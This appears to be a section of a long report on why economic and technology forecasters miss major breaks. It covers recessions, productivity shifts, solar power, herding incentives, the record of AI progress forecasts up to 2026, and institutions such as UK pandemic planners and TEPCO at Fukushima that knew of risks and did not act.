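Forecasts made in April of the year before a recession were almost six percentage points too high on average. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better than the private sector, and their errors had a correlation above 0.9. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports that an economist named Brigden also counted forecasts of downturns and found that, by the spring of the year in which downturns occurred, the IMF was forecasting fewer than a quarter as many as happened.

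The 153 recessions are not all independent tests. Forty of them happened in 2009, and Greece's long slump counts as six of them. Forecasters missed all 70 recessions before 2008, and all five successful early forecasts were for 2008 or later.

An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack information, may have little incentive to predict a recession, or may be slow to absorb news. To help choose between these explanations, they looked at booms, which they defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above a country's average. Forecasters missed those too, and even in December of a boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. Fear of wrongly announcing bad news can't explain this, but poor information, slow absorption of good and bad news alike, or a wish to stay close to other forecasters could.

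The false alarms are more informative about incentives. Only 5 of the 13 recession predictions made in April of the year before came true. If forecasters had predicted a recession only when they were nearly certain, because they feared for their reputations, most of these early predictions should have been right. The sample is small, but it doesn't suggest that forecasters were withholding reliable warnings.

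There is some evidence that forecasters absorb news slowly. When private forecasters cut a forecast by one point between October and the following April, they typically cut it by about another third of a point by the next October. If they took in all the news at once, the first cut would not predict the second. However, An and colleagues found no significant sign of this pattern in recession years.

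### Productivity

A forecaster who misses a recession may still be right about the economy's long-run growth. A lasting change in productivity growth is more serious for a budget office, and it resembles transformative AI more closely. CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) describes three such changes in US businesses outside farming:

- In 1974, growth in output per hour fell from 2.8% a year to about 1.5%. Most forecasters expected the old trend to continue, so their growth forecasts for the late 1970s were too high.
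- In 1997 it rose to more than 3% a year and stayed there for nearly a decade. For the first several years, forecasters underestimated the new trend.
- In 2006 it fell to 1.4%, for reasons that CBO says economists don't fully understand.

In the 1997 change, growth in output per hour roughly doubled. This is the nearest precedent for AI, since CBO attributes it to faster technical progress, especially in information technology, and to heavy investment in the new equipment. Forecasters took years to recognise the change, and CBO writes that such shifts are easy to identify only several years later.

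The White House and the private forecasters in the Blue Chip survey made errors similar to CBO's throughout, so the rules that bind budget offices can't be the main reason CBO missed these changes. Forecasters seem to have kept their predictions close to recent growth rates, which made them too low after 1997 and too high after 1974 and 2006.

#### Fifteen years of waiting for a recovery

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) began publishing official forecasts in 2010, after the financial crisis had slowed productivity growth. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2017) compares eight of its year-ahead forecasts with what happened, and productivity growth fell short of the forecast in all eight. In March 2015 the OBR expected output per hour to rise 5.2% by mid-2017, but it didn't rise at all.

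Until March 2016, the OBR assumed that productivity growth would return to its pre-crisis average of 2.2% a year by the end of each five-year forecast. It had reason to expect this, since firms might have been keeping workers they wouldn't need until demand recovered, and damaged banks might have been failing to lend to the best companies. Demand then recovered and the banks mostly did too, but productivity stayed weak.

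The error was also easy to overlook, because employment grew faster than the OBR expected. The same eight forecasts were too low on GDP growth four times, too high three times and right once, so anyone who checked only GDP would have seen no consistent bias.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) lowered its assumption for productivity growth to 2.0% in March 2016 and 1.8% that November, and made a larger cut a year later. OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) reduces it again, from 1.3% to 1.0%. Actual growth averaged 0.6% a year in the 2010s and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024.

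Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, blame the type of model the office uses, which pulls forecasts back towards an old average. A simple version is

next year's growth = old average + ½ × (this year's growth − old average).

Suppose the old average is 2.2% and growth has fallen permanently to 0.2%. The model forecasts 1.2% for next year, 1.7% for the year after and 1.95% for the third year. The error grows with each year forecast, approaching the full two-point fall. Forecasts made next year will have the same errors unless someone lowers the average.

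Castle and colleagues propose a method that estimates the trend from the past two years. Before the pandemic, it was substantially more accurate than the OBR for forecasts more than about five quarters ahead. With data up to 2025, the two perform similarly up to about ten quarters ahead, beyond which the method's advantage grows steadily. Britain has had one long slump since 2010, which favours a method that quickly drops the old trend. The method would do worse after a temporary shock, and it can respond to a break only once the break appears in the data.

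The OBR now expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by 2030, twice CBO's figure, and thinks the effect could be larger later. In its optimistic scenario, which includes a bigger boost from AI, productivity grows 1.5% a year. This range is reasonable for an office whose forecasts have been too optimistic for fifteen years, but it would be of little help if AI transformed the economy.

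### Solar power

Forecasters have also underestimated the growth of solar power, even though it was easy to measure. In the main scenario of the International Energy Agency's 2017 *World Energy Outlook*, the world added roughly 75 gigawatts of solar capacity a year until 2040, about as much as it had added in 2016. It actually added nearly 100 gigawatts in 2017 and more than 400 in 2023. Earlier editions had also wrongly projected that annual installations would level off near their rate at the time.

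The IEA defends these scenarios by saying that they are not forecasts. They show what would follow from the policies that governments have adopted or announced, and governments later did more. This defence is fair for any single edition, as it is for CBO's baseline. But the projections also missed because solar panels became cheaper faster than the agency assumed. When a conditional projection misses in the same direction for more than a decade, people planning power grids need to know that its condition seldom holds.

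Extending the exponential trend would not have worked well either. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) reports that solar energy grew 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013 and calculates, as an illustration, that at that rate it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. Growth has since slowed to about 28% a year. In 2024, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of all energy.

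From 2013 to 2024, solar power grew about 15-fold. It would have grown about fourfold if yearly installations had stayed at their 2013 level, and almost 50-fold if the earlier growth rate had continued. Projections based on either assumption would have been wrong by a factor of three or four. The solar record is a good reason to distrust projections in which a fast-growing technology suddenly levels off, but it doesn't justify assuming that the technology's growth rate will last.

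### Being wrong alone

The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) why sensible people might hide what they believe. Their model is about managers choosing investments, but it applies to forecasters too. Employers can't observe ability directly. Able people tend to reach the same conclusion because they notice the same real evidence, while less able people respond to noise. Employers may therefore put a mistake down to bad luck if everyone made it, but someone who is wrong alone looks incompetent.

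Suppose a forecaster's reputation changes by these amounts:

| | Growth stays at 2% | Growth takes off |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 2%, like everyone else | +1 | −1 |
| Forecasts a take-off, alone | −8 | +4 |

With these numbers, a forecaster is better off predicting a take-off only if they think its chance is above 64%. Someone who privately thinks the chance is 60% should still publish a forecast of 2%. But if being the only one who is right would make the forecaster famous, and so is worth 20 instead of 4, they are better off predicting a take-off at any chance above 30%. Incentives can therefore lead forecasters to raise false alarms as well as to withhold predictions of a take-off they think is likely.

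Tests on real forecasters have found both effects. Owen Lamont's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) studied the named economists whose yearly forecasts appeared in *Business Week*. As they became older and more established, their forecasts became more extreme and less accurate. This fits the idea that younger forecasters stay close to the consensus because they have more to lose. Tom Stark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia repeated the test on an anonymous survey and didn't find the same pattern. We would expect this difference if reputation was the cause, though the two surveys also differ in other ways.

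*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999), found that independent forecasters, who gain the most from publicity, strayed further from the consensus than those who worked for banks and industrial companies. But publicity doesn't always go to the best forecasters. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) found in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that economists who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes in a *Wall Street Journal* survey tended to have worse records overall. If growth takes off, some people who predicted it will get more credit than their judgement deserves.

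These studies cover forecasts that could be checked within a year or two. For a 75-year projection, the professional risk of predicting a take-off comes almost entirely from how colleagues and legislators react now, and the reward for being right would come too late to matter. Herding could therefore be stronger at long horizons, but nobody has tested this.

Herding also has trouble explaining a central forecast of 2% unless forecasters privately expect something quite different. A forecaster who gives a take-off a 10% chance will publish 2% under either set of payoffs above, but so will an honest forecaster with the same belief who is asked for the most likely outcome. Most of the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected growth near the trend, and bond prices suggest that investors do too. There is little sign that economists privately expect fast growth, unless they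 were also guarding their reputations in the survey. Incentives may have more influence on which possibilities economists study.

### What economists are rewarded for studying

Academic economics increasingly rewards measurement. *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing* (Hamermesh, 2013) found that pure theory fell from more than half of the articles in three leading journals in 1983 to about a fifth in 2011. An economist can give ChatGPT to half of a company's staff and measure the result against a control group within months, but has no data on what happens when machines can do nearly all work.

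In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020), the Nobel laureate George Akerlof argued that the profession favours "hard" (precise) work over "soft" work, and so neglects important problems that are difficult to study precisely. His article is about economics as a whole rather than AI, and it is more an insider's argument than a measurement. But transformative AI fits his description of a neglected problem well.

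This bias could affect official forecasts even if no forecaster were timid, because budget offices and actuaries rely on published research. If most of that research measures how the chatbots of 2023 affected call centres and office writing, a conscientious reader will estimate small effects from AI, even though the economists who did the research may have no view about 2040.

Economists do sometimes study possibilities for which they lack data. They have written a great deal about climate catastrophes that haven't happened, and growth theorists were publishing models of full automation well before ChatGPT. The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus devised tests for an approaching "economic singularity", an explosion of growth driven by computing, and concluded in 2021 that it was not near. These topics would have been riskier for a doctoral student who needed a job than for an economist with a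 secure position and a taste for theory.

The incentives have changed quickly since 2025. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which runs the best-known conferences in American economics, held its first conference on AI in 2017, and the resulting book dealt mainly with systems built for narrow tasks. Brynjolfsson opened the NBER's September 2025 conference on transformative AI by saying, on behalf of all three organisers, that economists needed "to radically increase our attention to AI". Agrawal and colleagues report that the book from that conference contains sixteen papers, on subjects from market power to the tax system. Growth models, surveys, studies of bond prices and budget scenarios have followed.

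The NBER book on transformative AI has more than two dozen authors, including the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, although people in online discussions sometimes claim that fewer than a dozen economists take the subject seriously. The book shows that a respected economist can now work on transformative AI without embarrassment. It doesn't show that the contributors expect the technology, because the organisers told them to assume that it exists. Microsoft, which sells AI, helps fund the NBER programme behind the conference, so economists now have a financial incentive to study transformative AI as well as an incentive to ignore it.

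If academic incentives were the main reason economists forecast 2% growth, their forecasts should start to rise as the new research spreads. If economists study transformative AI closely and still expect 2%, that would be much stronger evidence for steady growth than their earlier silence was.

### Missed breaks and low probabilities

A good forecaster will miss most breaks if breaks are rare and hard to time. Suppose the available evidence shows that an eighth of countries have a 40% chance of recession next year and the rest have an 8% chance. Overall, 12% of country-years are then recessions, as in An and colleagues' data. A forecaster who knew these odds exactly would never call a recession the most likely outcome, and so would miss all 153 recessions. Predicting only 5 of the 153 therefore doesn't prove that the forecasters reasoned badly. Judging their reasoning would require knowing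 the probabilities they had in mind.

The Philadelphia Fed surveys professional forecasters on the probability that US output will fall in each of the next few quarters. In *Forecasting Recessions*, Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams (2009) compared those probabilities with a simple model that used only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The model predicted recessions a few quarters ahead better than the professionals did. Economists had known for years that this gap shrinks or turns negative before recessions, so the professionals were giving too little weight to evidence they already had. The survey is anonymous, so they were probably not doing this to protect their reputations.

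In An and colleagues' data, the average growth forecast for advanced economies, across good and bad years, started at about 3% and drifted down over the next two years. Forecasts that properly averaged in the 12% chance of a recession should not fall so regularly. One innocent explanation is that many forecasters publish the most likely outcome, as CBO says the Federal Reserve has done recently. The most likely outcome is a normal year, and recessions pull the average below it.

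Official forecasters differ in how they treat such events. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) describes its central forecast as the middle of the possible outcomes, but also as conditional on no positive or negative shocks. Both descriptions can be accurate only if positive and negative shocks are about equally likely and equally large. If the OBR counts a sudden advance in AI as a shock, its central forecast excludes one by design, however likely its staff think it is.

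The ranges around official forecasts should correct for this, but forecasters base them largely on their own past errors. Under CBO's method, if its errors have been well behaved, about two-thirds of future outcomes should fall within one typical past error of the forecast. The OBR also draws on its past performance. This approach works well for risks that have occurred before. CBO's record of errors starts in 1976 and covers the changes of 1997 and 2006, so its range makes some allowance for another change of that size.

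A forecast should allow for shifts in productivity growth, because they aren't very rare. There were three in the 75 years from 1948 to 2022, a rate of 4% a year, which implies about a one-in-three chance of one in any given decade. If AI raised productivity growth as much as computers did after 1997, output per hour would grow about 1.5 percentage points faster, fifteen times the effect that CBO currently assumes.

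No rich country has had a several-fold rise in growth since the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) began forecasting, so CBO's past errors don't include failing to predict one. Neither CBO nor the Social Security Trustees publish a separate probability for such a rise, so if one happened, nobody could check whether they had underestimated its probability.

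## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can yet score forecasts of transformative growth, but the target dates of many forecasts about AI itself have passed. Most forecasters underestimated AI systems' test scores and AI companies' revenue, but the wider economy has so far grown roughly as they expected.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting contest about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports the forecasts of 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with a tested record of unusually accurate probability forecasts) and 89 were experts. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other participants more accurate.

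Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have since been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the results that AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
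| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Based on the table, the superforecasters scored about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58, so both groups would have done far better by answering 50% to every question. But their errors on the four questions are closer to one mistake than to four, because all four results depended on how fast language models would improve.

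*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts two earlier forecasting contests that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran, one in 2021 and one for 2023. In both, AI progressed faster than forecast, and the experts missed by more than the professional forecasters did.

The tournament's participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't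 happen. The continuity assumption therefore worked well for most of the tournament's questions but badly for those about AI.

### Benchmark scores since 2025

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

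Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The update may account for some of the later rise, but models had already passed 32% before it, a year earlier than Todd forecast.

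The largest miss was on unsolved mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize-class problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also judged gains in test scores by the number of percentage points. On a test where progress is exponential at first, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. People make the same mistake when estimating how savings or epidemics grow. Todd says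 he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025.

Todd made some of these forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The panel's later forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that ability had improved less than the score suggested, because 33% meant solving five problems out of fifteen and earlier models had together already solved three of them.

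*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey, conducted in April and May 2026, about the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

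Some forecasters did see the progress coming. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and its social media posts, who forecast the end of 2025 about a year ahead:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
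| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group was inclined to expect fast progress, and its forecasts of benchmark results were about right.

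### Company revenue

Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the questionnaire, which used an old figure for OpenAI and so listed current revenue as $4.7 billion. Epoch AI thinks the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying the forecasters' growth rate to that figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion and removed roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose almost fivefold in a year, which few of them expected.

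Forecasts of AI revenue also proved too low in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within a year, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. On most other measures, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised the estimate to 75%.

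Some revenue forecasts may have been too high rather than too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's revenue is running $20 billion below earlier projections.

Forecasts of AI revenue can be far off without a noticeable effect on GDP. A hundred billion dollars is about 0.1% of world output, and part of it replaces customers' spending on other things. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year from July 2026, it would reach $2.7 trillion in mid-2029, between 2% and 3% of world output. Economists could hardly overlook that, but nobody knows whether revenue can keep tripling.

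### Growth in the US economy

Recent US growth has been strong but within its historical range. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Santos (2026), in *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*. The first estimate was 3.4%, and analysts had expected a revision to 3.5%. Quarterly rates vary widely. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, reports 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, and attributes the latest surge to AI investment and consumer spending. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI it runs makes anyone more productive.

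Productivity is the better measure of AI's effect on the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour in nonfarm business rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, a figure the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revises to 2.4%. Output per hour has risen 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. The Social Security Trustees assume long-run growth of 2.00% a year for the same sector.

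Growth is a few tenths of a point above the Trustees' long-run assumption, and CBO has said it will raise its own forecast, but these changes are smaller than transformative AI would imply. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, which Todd notes is what he and most other forecasters expected.

Labour's share of output is further from official assumptions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 52.7% for nonfarm businesses, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The Trustees, who use a broader measure, expect labour's share to recover over the next decade. Many things besides AI can lower labour's share, and it had been falling for years before ChatGPT.

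Benchmark scores and economic growth can diverge because benchmarks leave out much of the work that follows the tested task. *The Wire* relays an *Ars Technica* report on a study in which AI coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code.

### Predictions of rapid change that failed

In the past, an economic forecaster who believed the boldest AI researchers would have made much worse forecasts than one who ignored them. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted with Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but sixty years later they still can't.

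Driverless cars have a similar history. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither company met its deadline. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the predictions were wrong about the date and the scale but right that driverless taxis were possible.

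The best-known figure for job losses comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what technology could do, and wrote that they made no attempt to say how many jobs it would actually replace. Newspapers and politicians widely read the figure as a prediction of unemployment, but American employers added roughly 20 million jobs over the next ten years. Readers made the opposite mistake with Acemoglu's estimate, treating a calculation about the AI of 2023 as a limit on what AI will ever do.

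### How the choice of predictions affects the score

Whether AI forecasters look too timid or too bold depends heavily on whose predictions are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions, and by September 2026 only one of the five it had settled had come true. The failed predictions included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The successful one was about the Olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

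People publicize predictions that are striking, and these usually fail. Surprising events also get attention because they are striking. Suppose forecasters give each of a hundred events a 10% chance and ten of them happen. Their probabilities were exactly right, but if journalists write only about those ten, readers will conclude that the forecasters gave a 10% chance to things that always happen.

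How accurate a forecast looks also depends on the scoring rule. AI Forecast Ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as slightly too optimistic. This may be why he judges company leaders' forecasts less harshly.

Benchmarks are biased toward showing surprising progress. Researchers build new tests from tasks that current models can't do, so scores start near zero and any surprising change has to be a rise. FrontierMath scores, for example, were around 2% when the 2025 survey opened. There are also no contests to predict which abilities will stall.

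The fairest test scores every question in a set fixed before the answers were known. The 2022 tournament comes close to this, so its underestimates of AI progress are more convincing evidence than a list of famous errors, though they cover only a few related questions. Forecasts look more accurate in larger collections. *The knowability of the future* examines about a million resolved prediction market contracts and finds that events happened about as often as the prices implied. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) notes that the same study found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, so good average accuracy doesn't rule out a bias about AI.

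The way forecasters revise their estimates is further evidence, and it doesn't depend on which famous predictions someone chooses to cite. Forecasters who take in all news immediately should move their estimates earlier about as often as later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and finds that every group has moved its estimates for human-level AI earlier in recent years. This looks more like forecasters absorbing news slowly than like bad luck, although a single large surprise, such as ChatGPT, could also have moved every group in the same direction.

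### From AI forecasts to growth forecasts

The record of the past four years gives less reason to doubt that very capable AI will come soon. But it is almost no evidence of how much such AI would raise economic growth, which is what the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues mostly disagreed about.

The difference shows up in the arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 14% chance and expects 2% growth without it. After seeing how often people have underestimated AI, they double the chance to 28%:

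| Growth expected if AI progress is rapid | Average forecast at 14% | Average forecast at 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 4.2% |

Someone who thinks that even rapid progress would yield only 3.5% growth can concede the whole record of underestimates and barely change their forecast.

Accuracy on short-term questions does not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had no significant correlation with their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate in forecasting the 2025 benchmarks.

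The underestimates matter differently to CBO and to the Trustees. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outdoes a top-tenth professional at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. This implies about a 20% overall chance by 2039, so CBO can still treat such AI as unlikely within its ten-year window, unless the panel is again underestimating the pace of progress. The Trustees' projection runs to 2100. If the median expert is right, such AI will probably arrive within that period, and productivity growth will stay near 1.63% only if the AI has little effect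 on it.

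## Institutions that knew of a risk and did not act on it

A forecaster can believe that very capable AI will probably arrive this century and still leave a growth projection unchanged. Governments, companies and international bodies have likewise described other risks in one document and planned in another as if they couldn't happen. After some of the resulting disasters, official investigators read the internal papers and questioned the people involved. Nobody has investigated a budget office's treatment of AI in this way, so the older cases are the best available evidence of how an organisation sets aside a known risk.

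In a 2004 book, the business school professors Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins called such disasters "predictable surprises". *Predictable Surprises, by Bazerman and Watkins* (2005), a review of the book, quotes their definition of one as an event that surprises people who already had all the information they needed to anticipate it. Bazerman and Watkins divide avoiding one into recognising the threat, giving it priority and mobilising people to deal with it. In the Harvard Gazette's *missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman says that people who brush off bad news are often somewhere between not noticing and noticing without acting.

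The division into stages is useful because "they knew and did nothing" can describe quite different failures. An organisation that misread the evidence needs better analysis, while one that wrote a good plan but never carried it out needs someone to implement it.

### The UK's pandemic plans

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) examines how well the UK had prepared for a pandemic before Covid-19. Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, which can take evidence under oath and compel people to hand over documents.

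From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, the British government's risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him on his first day that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, based on the three pandemics of the twentieth century, and that 750,000 people could die in a reasonable worst case. At 3% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years is about 26%.

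The planners assumed that any other new disease would be far smaller:

| | Deaths in the UK |
|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic, 2019 planning scenario | 820,000 |
| Other new infectious disease, 2019 planning scenario | 200 |
| Covid-19, up to June 2023 | more than 225,000 |

The health department based the figure of 200 on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Its expert committee had called an outbreak of that size likely but warned that it couldn't estimate the chance of anything larger. Planners then prepared for a small outbreak and an influenza pandemic, but not for anything in between, such as Covid-19.

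The government's 2011 influenza strategy also had a serious flaw. It assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, and aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. It contained no serious plan for mass testing, tracing or quarantine. Hancock told the inquiry that this was a bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. The government never updated the strategy and in effect abandoned it in 2020.

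Officials had two chances to find these problems. In February 2016 they simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. They listed 12 actions to take, including writing a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak. The health department assigned none of them to anyone, and nobody wrote the paper.

That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. They concluded that the UK's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. The government set up a board to act on the exercise's 22 lessons by early 2018. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and work on 14 of the lessons was still incomplete in June 2020.

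Many of the staff had moved to preparing for a no-deal Brexit. Hallett accepts that this delayed the work but finds that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. She also blames a confusing set of overlapping bodies, jargon that hid unfinished tasks, and groupthink among advisers. The expert committees mostly answered the questions officials gave them. A member of the committee on new respiratory viruses said that this work filled its agendas and left no time to consider the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza.

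Economists paid even less attention to the risk of a pandemic. The Treasury planned only for economic and financial emergencies. Richard Hughes, then chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, told the inquiry that pandemics had been at the top of the government's risk registers for a decade but had attracted "relatively little (and in hindsight far too little) attention" from economists.

### Fukushima and Onagawa

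Almost three years before a very large tsunami hit its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had an estimate showing that one could. TEPCO originally designed the plant for a tsunami of about 3 metres and raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. That year, a government earthquake panel warned that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including off Fukushima, where none was on record. In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO applied this warning to the plant and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

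By July 2008, TEPCO had an estimate that a tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi plant could reach 15.7 metres. A seawall would have cost tens of billions of yen. That month, managers decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method behind the estimate, and kept using a design figure of about 6 metres in the meantime. TEPCO reported the estimate to its regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment and led to three meltdowns.

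In 2012, an investigation commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. TEPCO had resisted new safety rules because they might interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, and the regulator had been too close to the industry to insist on them. That October, TEPCO acknowledged that staff had feared safety improvements would make local people doubt the existing plants and might force the company to shut them. They had recent reason to fear a shutdown, because an earthquake in 2007 had closed TEPCO's largest plant and pushed the company into its first annual loss in nearly three decades.

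Other plants on the same coast did better:

| Plant | Protected up to | Tsunami in 2011 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 10 m (ground level) | about 14–15 m | three meltdowns |
| Onagawa | 13.8 m (ground level after the earthquake) | about 13 m | safe shutdown |
| Tokai Daini | 6.1 m (wall around cooling pumps) | about 5.4 m | safe shutdown; one of three emergency generators lost |

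Onagawa was the nuclear plant closest to the earthquake. When the Tohoku Electric Power Company planned it in the late 1960s, written records suggested tsunamis of about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, argued for a much higher site, reportedly because of accounts of a great tsunami in the year 869. The company chose a height of 14.8 metres. The earthquake lowered the land by a metre, leaving the plant less than a metre above the tsunami. At Fukushima, by contrast, TEPCO had cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres, partly to make it cheaper to pump seawater.

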